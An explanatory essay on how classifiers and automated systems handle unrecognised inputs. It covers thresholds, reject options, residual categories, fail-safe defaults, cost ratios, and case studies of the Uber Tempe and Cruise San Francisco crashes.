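# Default actions for unrecognised inputs and the value choices they contain

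## Categories, thresholds and fallback actions

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one category on a fixed list. Spam filters sort email this way, and diagnostic software sorts tumours into benign and malignant. Eventually a classifier receives an unrecognised input, which is one that belongs to none of the categories or that the program cannot place in one with enough confidence. Whatever the program then does with the input, including nothing, is its fallback action. A fallback action that applies unless someone changes it is a default.

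Fallback actions determine which errors a system makes and whom they affect. A spam filter that delivers every message it cannot classify will let some frauds through to the reader, while one that deletes those messages will lose some real letters, whose senders may never find out. Data about email cannot show which error is worse. The stakes are usually small with email, but they can be much higher in other systems. In 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian whom its software had not classified consistently.

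### From an input to an action

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster 2024) describes a classifier as a system that answers one question from a finite set of answers. One of its examples is identifying the breed of a dog in a photograph, with four possible answers: husky, Labrador, dachshund and retriever. In training, developers supply photographs labelled with the correct breeds, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match as many labels as possible. The program then receives unlabelled photographs and can answer only with one of the four breeds. It cannot answer "cat" or, unless someone adds that option, "I do not know".

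Most classifiers compute a score for each category before choosing one. Suppose an airline adds a dog breed classifier to its booking form. The airline accepts Labradors and dachshunds in the hold but not pugs or bulldogs, because snub-nosed dogs can have trouble breathing there. An owner uploads a photograph, and the classifier returns four scores that sum to 1, say 0.92 for Labrador, 0.05 for dachshund, 0.02 for bulldog and 0.01 for pug.

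The system still has to turn those numbers into a decision. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to a widely used Python library for machine learning, distinguishes estimating the chance of rain tomorrow from deciding whether to take an umbrella. A threshold is the score at which the system switches from one action to another. With two categories, scikit-learn's standard prediction function switches at a probability of 0.5, so a programmer who never chooses a threshold still uses one. With more categories, the usual rule is to choose the category with the highest score.

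A threshold can also let the classifier abstain, which means giving none of the defined answers. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey classifiers with this ability and write them as a function with one extra output, ∅. In its simplest form:

*m*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) if *c*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, and *m*(*x*) = ∅ otherwise.

Here *x* is the input, *h*(*x*) is the predicted category, *c*(*x*) is a confidence score (such as the highest of the four numbers) and *τ* is the threshold. In 1970, C. K. Chow addressed the mathematical problem of where best to set *τ*. But the formula ends at ∅ and doesn't cover what then happens to the photograph or the dog.

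A full description therefore has five parts: the category list, the score, the threshold, the fallback action and the recipient, who handles the cases the classifier leaves unrecognised. On the booking form these might be the four breeds, the top score, a threshold of 0.70, a message to the check-in desk, and a clerk. The parts depend on each other. If the airline lowers the threshold to 0.40, the clerk receives fewer cases and more dogs fly with doubtful labels. If it adds twenty breeds to the list, some previously unrecognised dogs are now recognised, but others that used to get a confident answer now fall between two similar breeds.

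### The mongrel and the chair

Suppose an owner uploads a photograph of a cross between a pug and a Labrador to this form, and the scores are 0.48 pug, 0.46 Labrador, 0.04 bulldog and 0.02 dachshund. The input lies between known categories, and abstaining for that reason is called ambiguity rejection. If an owner uploads a photograph of a chair by mistake, the input is unlike anything in the training data, and abstaining for that reason is called novelty rejection.

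A threshold of 0.70 catches the mongrel but may well miss the chair. The scores for the four dog breeds have to sum to 1 whatever is in the picture, so a low brown chair could score 0.81 for dachshund. That score would mean only that the chair resembles a dachshund more than it resembles the other three breeds. To catch the chair, the system has to compare the photograph with the training photographs. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this sort of check as a filter that can run before the classifier. Schuster points out that such a check typically needs only the training inputs, not their breed labels. A test for ambiguity needs the labels, and often the trained classifier as well.

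The remedies differ too. Schuster imagines a classifier trained on summer photographs that then receives a picture of a dog in the snow. The picture looks novel even though the dog's breed may be on the list, and more varied training data would fix that. More data may not help with the mongrel, because Hendrickx and colleagues describe regions where different categories share the same measured features, and adding examples does not remove that overlap. A better measurement, such as muzzle length, might help. So might adding "cross" to the airline's list, since that is the correct answer for this dog.

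### Systems with no fallback

Many systems have no reject option, but their design still determines a fallback action. The system assigns an unrecognised input to the nearest category, drops it from the data, or halts.

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) shows forced placement and dropping unusually clearly because it compares several tools on the same people. Social scientists use these tools to infer race from names. The study sampled 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, and scored each tool on four categories. Two thousand of the voters fit none of the four: 60% had reported "Other", 26% American Indian and 14% more than one race. Any label for these voters was wrong under that scheme, so their results show only fallback behaviour.

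| Tool | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRU, surname only | 67.1% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 12.7% | 5.2% |
| WRU, surname and county | 44.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| pyethnicity | 45.5% | 24.2% | 12.4% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 14.3% | 12.4% | 16.4% | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.7% | 3.7% | 9.8% | 12.1% | 64.7% |

WRU uses US Census surname tables, and pyethnicity is a neural network trained on voter files. Pyethnicity is designed to label every name. When WRU uses surnames alone, 71% of its labels for these voters are White. Adding the county lowers that share to 50%, although the voters' own answers are the same and neither set of labels is right. Predictrace looks surnames up in a census list and gives no label to those it cannot find. Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, could answer "Unknown" or refuse, and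 it left almost two thirds of the group blank.

An analyst who received only pyethnicity's output could not tell that these people existed. Haiku's blanks are visible, but an analyst who deletes them also removes these people from the data.

A program can also halt one step earlier, when it converts words in the input into numbers. In scikit-learn, the `OneHotEncoder` does this conversion, and its `handle_unknown` setting controls what happens to unseen values. If the training data contained the coat colours black, brown and white and a new record has "brindle", the default setting, `error`, stops the operation. Setting it to `ignore` instead writes a row of zeros, as though the dog had no coat colour. By default, a companion library from scikit-learn-contrib encodes unseen values like any other value and raises no error. Two programmers can therefore write nearly the same line of code, and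 one will learn of a new value at once because the program stops, while the other's program continues.

### The fallback actions and who pays for them

Most fallback actions are versions of seven. The table applies each to the booking form.

| Fallback action | On the booking form | Who gains | Who loses when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The booking goes through with no breed check | Owners in a hurry, and the airline's sales | A snub-nosed dog in the hold |
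| Guess | The form uses the breed with the highest score | The airline, which gets an answer for every photograph | The dog or the owner, depending on the direction of the mistake |
| Block | The form rejects the booking | Dogs that would have been at risk | Owners of dogs that could have flown safely |
| Stop | The form shuts down until an engineer has looked at it | Anyone whom a faulty form would have harmed | Every other customer, including those with ordinary Labradors |
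| Refuse | The form gives no verdict and leaves the matter there | The airline, which avoids a wrong answer | Owners who needed an answer and have to find one elsewhere |
| Ask | The form requests another photograph or breed papers | Owners who have them | Owners who do not, and anyone short of time |
| Hand over | A clerk decides | Owners with unusual dogs | The clerk, the people in the queue, and the owner or dog if the clerk errs |

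Blocking and refusing are easily confused. A system that blocks prevents something from happening, while a system that refuses withholds an answer and may leave the person free to act. Ignoring a case is fail-open if it lets the case through, and blocking is fail-closed. Deferral means handing the case to a person or another system.

In several rows, the airline chooses the action and someone else bears the consequences of a mistake. Guessing is the most comfortable choice for an operator because it creates no queue or complaints about unanswered cases, and wrong guesses look exactly like correct ones. A less noticeable form of guessing is common in product design. In its guidance on fallbacks, Microsoft suggests switching to an older technology or a simpler model when uncertainty is too high, and notes that users may not notice if the results are similar. It also advises designers to consider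 informing users, particularly when the stakes are high.

Handing over to a person is often the responsible choice, but Microsoft also lists ways it can fail: the signal comes too late or is unclear, or the person does not know how to take over or what to do next. The form also needs a fallback action in case the clerk has not replied by the time the flight leaves, so the airline must choose again from the options in the table.

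### Residual categories

Designers of paper forms used a box marked "Other" to handle this problem long before anyone trained a classifier. In *Enacting silence* (2007), the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Geoffrey Bowker describe such residual categories as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent, and argue that examining them is ethical and political work.

*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists the formal versions, including "don't know", "refused to answer", "response unidentifiable", "none of the above" and "incoherent". Each can cover very different people. An "incoherent" response may come from someone with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of a minority language, or someone annoyed at being surveyed too often, and the recorded code does not distinguish them. The symbol ∅ has the same defect, because a system that does not log why it abstained records the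 mongrel and the chair identically.

Star also observes that people mostly use residual categories to get on with the main problem, and so stop examining them. Professional designers of large classifications are a partial exception. The standard list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand reserves codes ending in 99 for jobs "not elsewhere classified", and had 77 such categories when Star wrote. Its stated rule is that an occupation goes there when too few people hold it. Star objects that this rule makes the prime minister a residual. Applied to diseases, it would do the same to a rare case of bubonic plague.

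Spreading the cases that fit no specific category across the list, as the occupation codes do, keeps them from ruining any one part of the data but makes their total hard to see. The International Classification of Diseases also spread them out. Jacques Bertillon, the French statistician behind its early versions, estimated that more than half of the causes of death in Paris in 1900 would count as "other" if all the residual categories were combined.

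Machine learning datasets can include these boxes as ordinary categories. *Antipatterns in Software Classification Taxonomies* (2022) uses the term "sink category" for a label that absorbs whatever is hard to place, and cites a dataset of software projects in which "Libs", "Utils" and "Misc" made up 30% of the examples. The examples in such a category may still have a lot in common. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) cites research on the 2000 US census in which 97% of people who ticked "Other" for race also ticked "Hispanic" for origin, so a developer who treats that group as noise is discarding a mostly Hispanic population.

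Sink categories are also hard to apply. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had a language model sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. They scored each type by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of true cases it found. "Other" scored lowest at 0.404, and the next lowest type scored 0.597. They warn that a category defined mostly by exclusions can attract too many cases, too few, or both, when the instructions do not spell out what belongs in it.

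### In what sense the choice is hidden

A fallback can go unnoticed even when its setting is in public, documented code. Usually there is no record that anyone compared the possible errors and chose among them. For example, a programmer who leaves the encoder's `handle_unknown` at its default adopts a policy on unseen inputs that the library's developers chose for general use, without knowing about the airlines or dogs in the programmer's data. An "Other" category in a training set works in much the same way, because whoever labelled the examples decided what it would include.

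An untested branch of a program is harder to find. Suppose the airline's classifier passes one of two labels, "accept" or "reject", to the booking software. One developer writes a program that blocks the booking if the label is "reject" and otherwise lets it through. Another writes one that lets the booking through if the label is "accept" and otherwise blocks it. The programs behave identically on every photograph that produces one of the two labels, so testing them on ten thousand photographs of pugs and Labradors would not reveal the difference. They behave differently when the label is missing because a server timed out, or when a later version of the classifier adds a third label, "unsure". The first program then lets the booking through (fail-open), and the second blocks it (fail-closed). The developer may have chosen one order because the code read better.

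A single sentence in the prompt can change a language model's fallback action. Pipal and colleagues tried four wordings of their instruction on 200 voters. Under the basic wording, Claude Haiku labelled 50% of the names and got 80% of those right. When the instruction said that the labels would serve aggregate research, it labelled 82% and got 61% right. A researcher who adds such a sentence to get rid of the blanks changes the fallback from abstaining to guessing, although the edit looks like a change of tone.

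The same study also discloses one such choice. Its instruction offered "Middle Eastern" as an answer, but none of its four scored categories included it. Pipal and colleagues counted those answers as missing, then reran the analysis using the US Census convention, which counts them as White. The error in Haiku's estimate of the age gap between White and Black voters fell from 6.0 to 5.4 years.

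## Fallbacks that carry on, block or stop

Computer security has a rule for missing and unexpected labels. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls it "fail-safe defaults" and credits it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. A program that follows the rule denies access unless it finds a reason to allow it. The airline's booking software would therefore let a dog through only if the label is "accept".

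Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for denying access by default. In a large system, designers will give some files too little thought, so the default determines who can read them. Programmers also make mistakes, and the default affects whether anyone finds out. A legitimate user left off a list of permitted people will soon complain, but an intruder left off a list of blocked people gets in, and nobody may notice during normal use.

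One mechanism can be both fail-closed and fail-open. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit. Nobody outside can enter through it, not even honest customers, but anyone inside can leave through it, including thieves, although it is meant only for emergencies. Shops accept some theft because a locked exit can kill people in a fire.

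In the 1975 rule, "safe" means safe for the stored information. Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into three kinds: releasing information, modifying it, and denying its use to people entitled to it, for example by crashing the system. A fail-closed default guards against the first two but makes denial of use easier, because anything that disrupts the check also locks out legitimate users. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings for designers, not as absolute rules.

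The argument about complaints works for an employee who cannot open a file, but not for someone whose letter a spam filter has silently deleted. If wrongful refusals are the errors people complain about, operators will be under pressure to reduce those first, even when silent errors do more harm.

### Why a car cannot simply refuse

Denying access to a file leaves the file unchanged. A car travelling at 45 mph has no fallback that leaves its situation unchanged, because it keeps moving even if its software does nothing. Stopping may be harmless on a quiet street but deadly on a level crossing. Many cars stopping at once can also block the streets for other traffic, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

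Hard braking can also hurt people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, obtained the crash records of Uber's automated test cars. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the fatal crash in Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The list does not give the reason for each, so it is unclear how many followed needless braking, but a designer who had seen it would have had reason to worry about sudden stops.

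A "minimal risk condition" is the industry's name for the state a car should reach when it cannot go on. A 2018 Arizona executive order defined it as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, after the driving system fails. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that "minimal" is too strong, because the condition is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, and some other action might carry less risk.

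Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), used a graded list of fallbacks for faults in its cars. Cruise (2024) disclosed the list in a filing to California regulators:

| State of the car | Fallback action |
|---|---|
| Harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Complete the current trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
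| Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer out of places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The car stops in its lane only when it can do nothing better. Making this the last resort is reasonable if a sensor is broken and the main danger is traffic from behind, but it is a bad choice if someone is lying under the car.

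### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the car to test an automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over.

The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives its output for the last seconds before the crash:

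| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and travelling along the next lane |
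| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

The car began to slow slightly 1.5 seconds before impact because it was approaching a planned right turn. The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, but its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, so the car had time to stop. Several design rules determined what it did with that time, and each contained a choice about which errors to risk.

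Uber's software gave most classified objects a goal, such as following the lane, and predicted their paths from the goal and their past positions. It gave no goal to an object classed as "other", treated it as static, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. This fallback of ignoring the object makes for a smoother ride, because the car doesn't react to every signpost and rubbish bag beside the road. But Uber accepted the risk of overlooking something unidentified that was moving towards the car's lane, and people outside the car bore most of that risk.

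Uber in effect ranked an object's label above its movement. Whenever the classification changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its earlier positions. One reason to do this is that a changed label might mean the sensors have found a different object. But the woman's earlier positions were useful evidence however she was classified, and the software discarded them when it was struggling to identify her.

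Keeping the history would not have been enough. Even when a label lasted, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do.

Uber's software also assigned no explicit goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The design thus relied on pedestrians following a traffic rule, which put those who broke it at greater risk. Uber had reason to expect people to cross mid-block. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators reported meeting people who did so, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters.

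Uber's system defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that changed faster than 5 metres per second cubed (the limit on "jerk"). When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause protected people in the car and in the traffic behind it from such manoeuvres, but delayed the response to every real emergency. In Tempe, the car travelled about 60 feet during that second.

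After the pause, Uber's software calculated whether the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked up to the limit. If not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Braking harder could still have reduced injuries by slowing the impact, but Uber's rule gave no weight to that benefit.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these limits affected the impact speed. If the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, with no mechanical delay and within its jerk limit of 5, it would still have hit the woman at about 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Removing the pause alone would have made little difference at that late stage. The system's earlier failure to recognise that she was walking into the car's path had a larger effect.

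Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because the Uber and Volvo radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In a later test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

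### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than the software. It attributed this failure to her phone, which was streaming a television show and had distracted her throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including most of the last six seconds. She had a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

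Investigators listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. They attributed all three to the company's safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so the company knew of the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

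The NTSB also cited the pedestrian, who had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department, whose oversight of testing was insufficient. The NTSB does not assign legal blame in its findings.

The operator's failure and the design rules are part of the same fallback, because Uber suppressed braking on the assumption that a person would act during that second. The software sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms. It objected to combining the pause with a rule against braking for unavoidable crashes, in a car with so little other protection.

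Uber resumed public testing in December 2018 with almost all of these rules changed. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber removed the one-second pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the impact of an unavoidable crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put two people back in each car and began monitoring the driver's attention in real time.

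Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the pause. But the company had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined the cars to a one-mile loop, so this result does not settle whether the pause was needed at the old speed. Uber also ran the crash data through software from September 2018. In the simulation, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Software revised after a crash should be able to handle that same crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the system would handle the next unfamiliar case.

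### The San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. However, Exponent's account of the car's behaviour is based on recorded data, and much of it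 is unflattering.

Cruise treated unrecognised objects far more cautiously than Uber had. The classifier lost track of the woman as she tumbled off the Nissan, but the system still braked for "occupied space" ahead. After a collision, it grouped every object with pedestrians unless it was a motor vehicle or something similarly large, so an unclassified object got the same protection as a recognised person. Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification had not contributed to the dragging.

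The error came from a different classification, made by a collision detection system that had to estimate whether an impact was at the front, rear, left or right of the car. Just before contact, the car's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg. The system classified the impact as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact with a pedestrian, but its programmed response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane and stop there. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, it rejected the position and drove forward to find a better one.

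So a cautious default for unknown objects did not help, because the next step relied on a wrong guess about where the object was. The system could have had a separate fallback for when the location was uncertain, such as staying put until a person had looked.

A cruder rule ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The system registered this as a fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after first contact, still without detecting a trapped person. Without that fault, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

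Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the response after a collision is meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". Those aims are often compatible, since a car stuck in traffic can cause another crash. Here they conflicted, because pulling over would have helped drivers behind the car but harmed the woman underneath it. Koopman suspects that Cruise's engineers were responding to public criticism of earlier robotaxis that had blocked streets. This is a plausible inference, but the investigators did not document it.

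Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for Cruise's remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, and one later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. A short wait would have inconvenienced other drivers very little, but it might not have been enough, because the remote centre first described the event as a "minor collision". Exponent offers a simpler standard: an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

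Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in these circumstances. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles at the time of the crash, so road testing would probably not have exposed a fault that rare.

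### Triggering a fallback on purpose

Nobody had designed the inputs in either crash to confuse the car. But once outsiders know how a system reacts to uncertainty, some will deliberately cause that uncertainty. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, and the cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. The protesters needed no access to the software and only had to know how the cars would respond to a cone.

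Cruise and its competitors could not safely program their cars to ignore unexplained objects on the bonnet, because the next one might be a person. Caution about such objects made the cars easy to disable, but the October crash called for the same caution.

The same method works on services that only give answers. Small changes to a photograph, sometimes too faint for a person to see, can lower a classifier's confidence or make the image look unlike its training data. Suppose the airline's form receives 10,000 photographs a day and sends 1% of them, or 100, to the clerk. If someone uploads another 1,000 altered to look unfamiliar, total traffic rises by only 10%, but the clerk now has 1,100 cases, eleven times as many. Customers with unusual dogs wait behind the altered photographs, and some miss their flights. The usual rate of unrecognised inputs is therefore a poor guide to the rate under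 attack. An operator can also deliberately create uncertainty to avoid giving an answer, which is a problem for auditors.

These are denial-of-service attacks, which aim to make a system useless to other people. Fail-closed designs are vulnerable to them because almost any sufficiently strange input will make the system block, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate anything in particular.

Fail-open designs invite evasion, in which the attacker wants to get something through. A mail scanner that cannot read an encrypted attachment has to deliver it or block it. If it delivers such files, people who send malicious software will encrypt it, but if it blocks them, a payroll office can no longer email encrypted payslips. The strange input is equally easy to make in both cases, but the default changes who has a reason to make it. Vandals, protesters and rivals benefit when the input causes a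 blockage, while fraudsters and smugglers benefit when it gets through.

Keeping the fallback secret is a weak defence. Saltzer and Schroeder advise against designs that depend on attackers' ignorance, and anyone can discover a fallback by submitting something odd and watching what happens. Limiting how much each fallback affects is more promising. The scanner can hold an unreadable attachment and deliver the rest of the message, and the airline can cap how many photographs one account may send to the clerk. Attacks would still be possible, but the same damage would take more effort.

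A system that must stay fail-open can at least record what it let through. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can still get the papers but the owner will see the damage. They add that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a clever intruder could erase the traces. Recording also helps only if someone can still act on the loss afterwards. A log of attachments let through unread is worth keeping because a company can cancel a stolen password, but a log of unidentified objects in the road is useful only if the car can act on it in time to brake.

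## How error costs set a decision threshold

A log of attachments helps only after the scanner has let them through. Whether it lets them through depends on a threshold. When a system has only two possible actions, a short formula gives the threshold that minimises the expected harm from errors. Applying the formula requires the probability that something harmful is present and a judgement of how bad each kind of error would be.

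### The two-action rule

On the airline's booking form, the harmful condition is that the dog is snub-nosed, and the form can either block the booking or let it through. The form can estimate the probability of this condition, *p*, by adding the scores for pug and bulldog. Blocking a dog that could have flown safely is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Letting a snub-nosed dog into the hold is a false negative, with cost C_FN. We assume for now that correct decisions have no cost.

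If the form blocks the booking, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it lets the booking through, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is at least as good when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose the airline decides that putting a snub-nosed dog in the hold is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing a booking. Then C_FP is 1, C_FN is 9, and the threshold is 1/10. The form should block any dog with at least a 10% chance of being snub-nosed. Batches of 100 dogs show why:

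| Chance that each dog is snub-nosed | Cost of blocking all 100 | Cost of letting all 100 through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 45 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 |
| 30% | 70 | 270 |
| 50% | 50 | 450 |

At 30%, most of the dogs could fly safely. A form that acted on the more likely condition would let all of them through, which would cost almost four times as much as blocking them. Elkan (2001) similarly argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

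Multiplying both costs by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so the airline can set it without putting a price on a dog's life. The airline only has to decide how many wrongly refused bookings are as bad as one snub-nosed dog in the hold. That number is the cost ratio, *c*, and the threshold is 1/(1 + *c*).

Correct decisions often have costs and benefits too. The philosopher Robert Long covers them in a more general formula. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives each of the four outcomes a value: true positive (TP), false positive (FP), true negative (TN) and false negative (FN). Acting is then better when

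*p* > (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

A false positive is worse than the correct decision by TN − FP, and a false negative is worse by TP − FN.

Elkan's credit card example shows how much these values can vary from case to case. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these values, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment above 15%, and a $1,000 payment above 4%.

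Elkan also warns designers to measure every value from the same baseline. For example, a bank might gain 1 unit when a customer repays a loan and lose 5 when the customer defaults. Refusing a loan earns nothing, so the bank should refuse when the chance of default is above 1/6, or about 17%. If it counts the missed gain twice, once as profit from lending and again as a cost of refusing, the threshold rises to 29% and the bank makes loans that it expects to lose money on.

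A single threshold can do a lot of damage when the stakes differ between people. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, calculated the effect for a planner choosing between two treatments for four groups, whose best thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. They measured maximum regret, the furthest that average welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fall below the best achievable level under any possible true risks. The lowest maximum regret was 0.28 for a planner who had perfectly accurate probabilities but used one threshold for all four groups, and 0.20 for a planner who knew each group's stakes but had no data on its risks.

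### Reading a threshold backwards

The rule also runs in reverse. If a system acts at threshold *t*, and that threshold minimises its expected costs, then the cost ratio must be

*c* = C_FN / C_FP = (1 − *t*) / *t*.

In *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook used this inversion to study systems whose designers had never stated a ratio. The table applies it to several thresholds, two of them from the Facebook team's hypothetical examples. The insurance threshold comes from the scikit-learn guide, where an algorithm chose it to maximise a measure of business value. The lowest threshold comes from a US guideline, cited by Dominitz and Manski, on when to consider preventive drugs for women at risk of breast cancer.

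| Decision | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Filter a post as spam | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| scikit-learn's standard prediction | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prescribe chemotherapy | 0.2 | 4 |
| Block a dog at 1 to 9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Insurance example | about 0.02 | about 49 |
| Consider a drug to prevent breast cancer | 0.0166 | 59 |

A ratio below 1, as in the spam example, means the false positive is the worse error. Bakalar and colleagues suppose in that example that wrongly filtering one honest post is as bad as showing readers ten pieces of spam. Wrongful filtering mostly harms publishers, while spam harms readers, so the ratio also sets how much each group's interests count. The chemotherapy ratio doesn't weigh one group against another, because both errors harm the same patient.

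A threshold of 0.5 implies that both kinds of error have equal costs, even if nobody decided that they did. On the booking form, it would treat putting a snub-nosed dog in the hold as no worse than refusing a booking. Few airlines would defend that view, but an airline that used the standard prediction function would be acting on it. The scikit-learn guide describes such built-in cut-offs as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases".

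### Costs that nobody chose

Training penalises a classifier's mistakes on the training examples, and a setting called the class weight multiplies the penalty for each category. In scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, a common method for estimating probabilities, every class has a default weight of one. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, argues that leaving this default in place is itself a decision about which error is worse, and that no calculation can make it for the programmer. "Decision" may be too strong a word if the programmer never noticed the setting, but the resulting classifier is the same as if they had chosen it deliberately.

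Class weights and thresholds both apply the same cost ratio, and Elkan proved how to convert one into the other. For an algorithm that switches at 0.5, counting every snub-nosed dog in the training data nine times has the same effect, in theory, as training on the original data and switching at 0.1. A developer who does both applies the ratio twice, and the form will block dogs with as little as a 1 in 82 chance of being snub-nosed. Elkan recommends training on the original data and setting the threshold explicitly, partly because reweighting has little effect on some common kinds of classifier.

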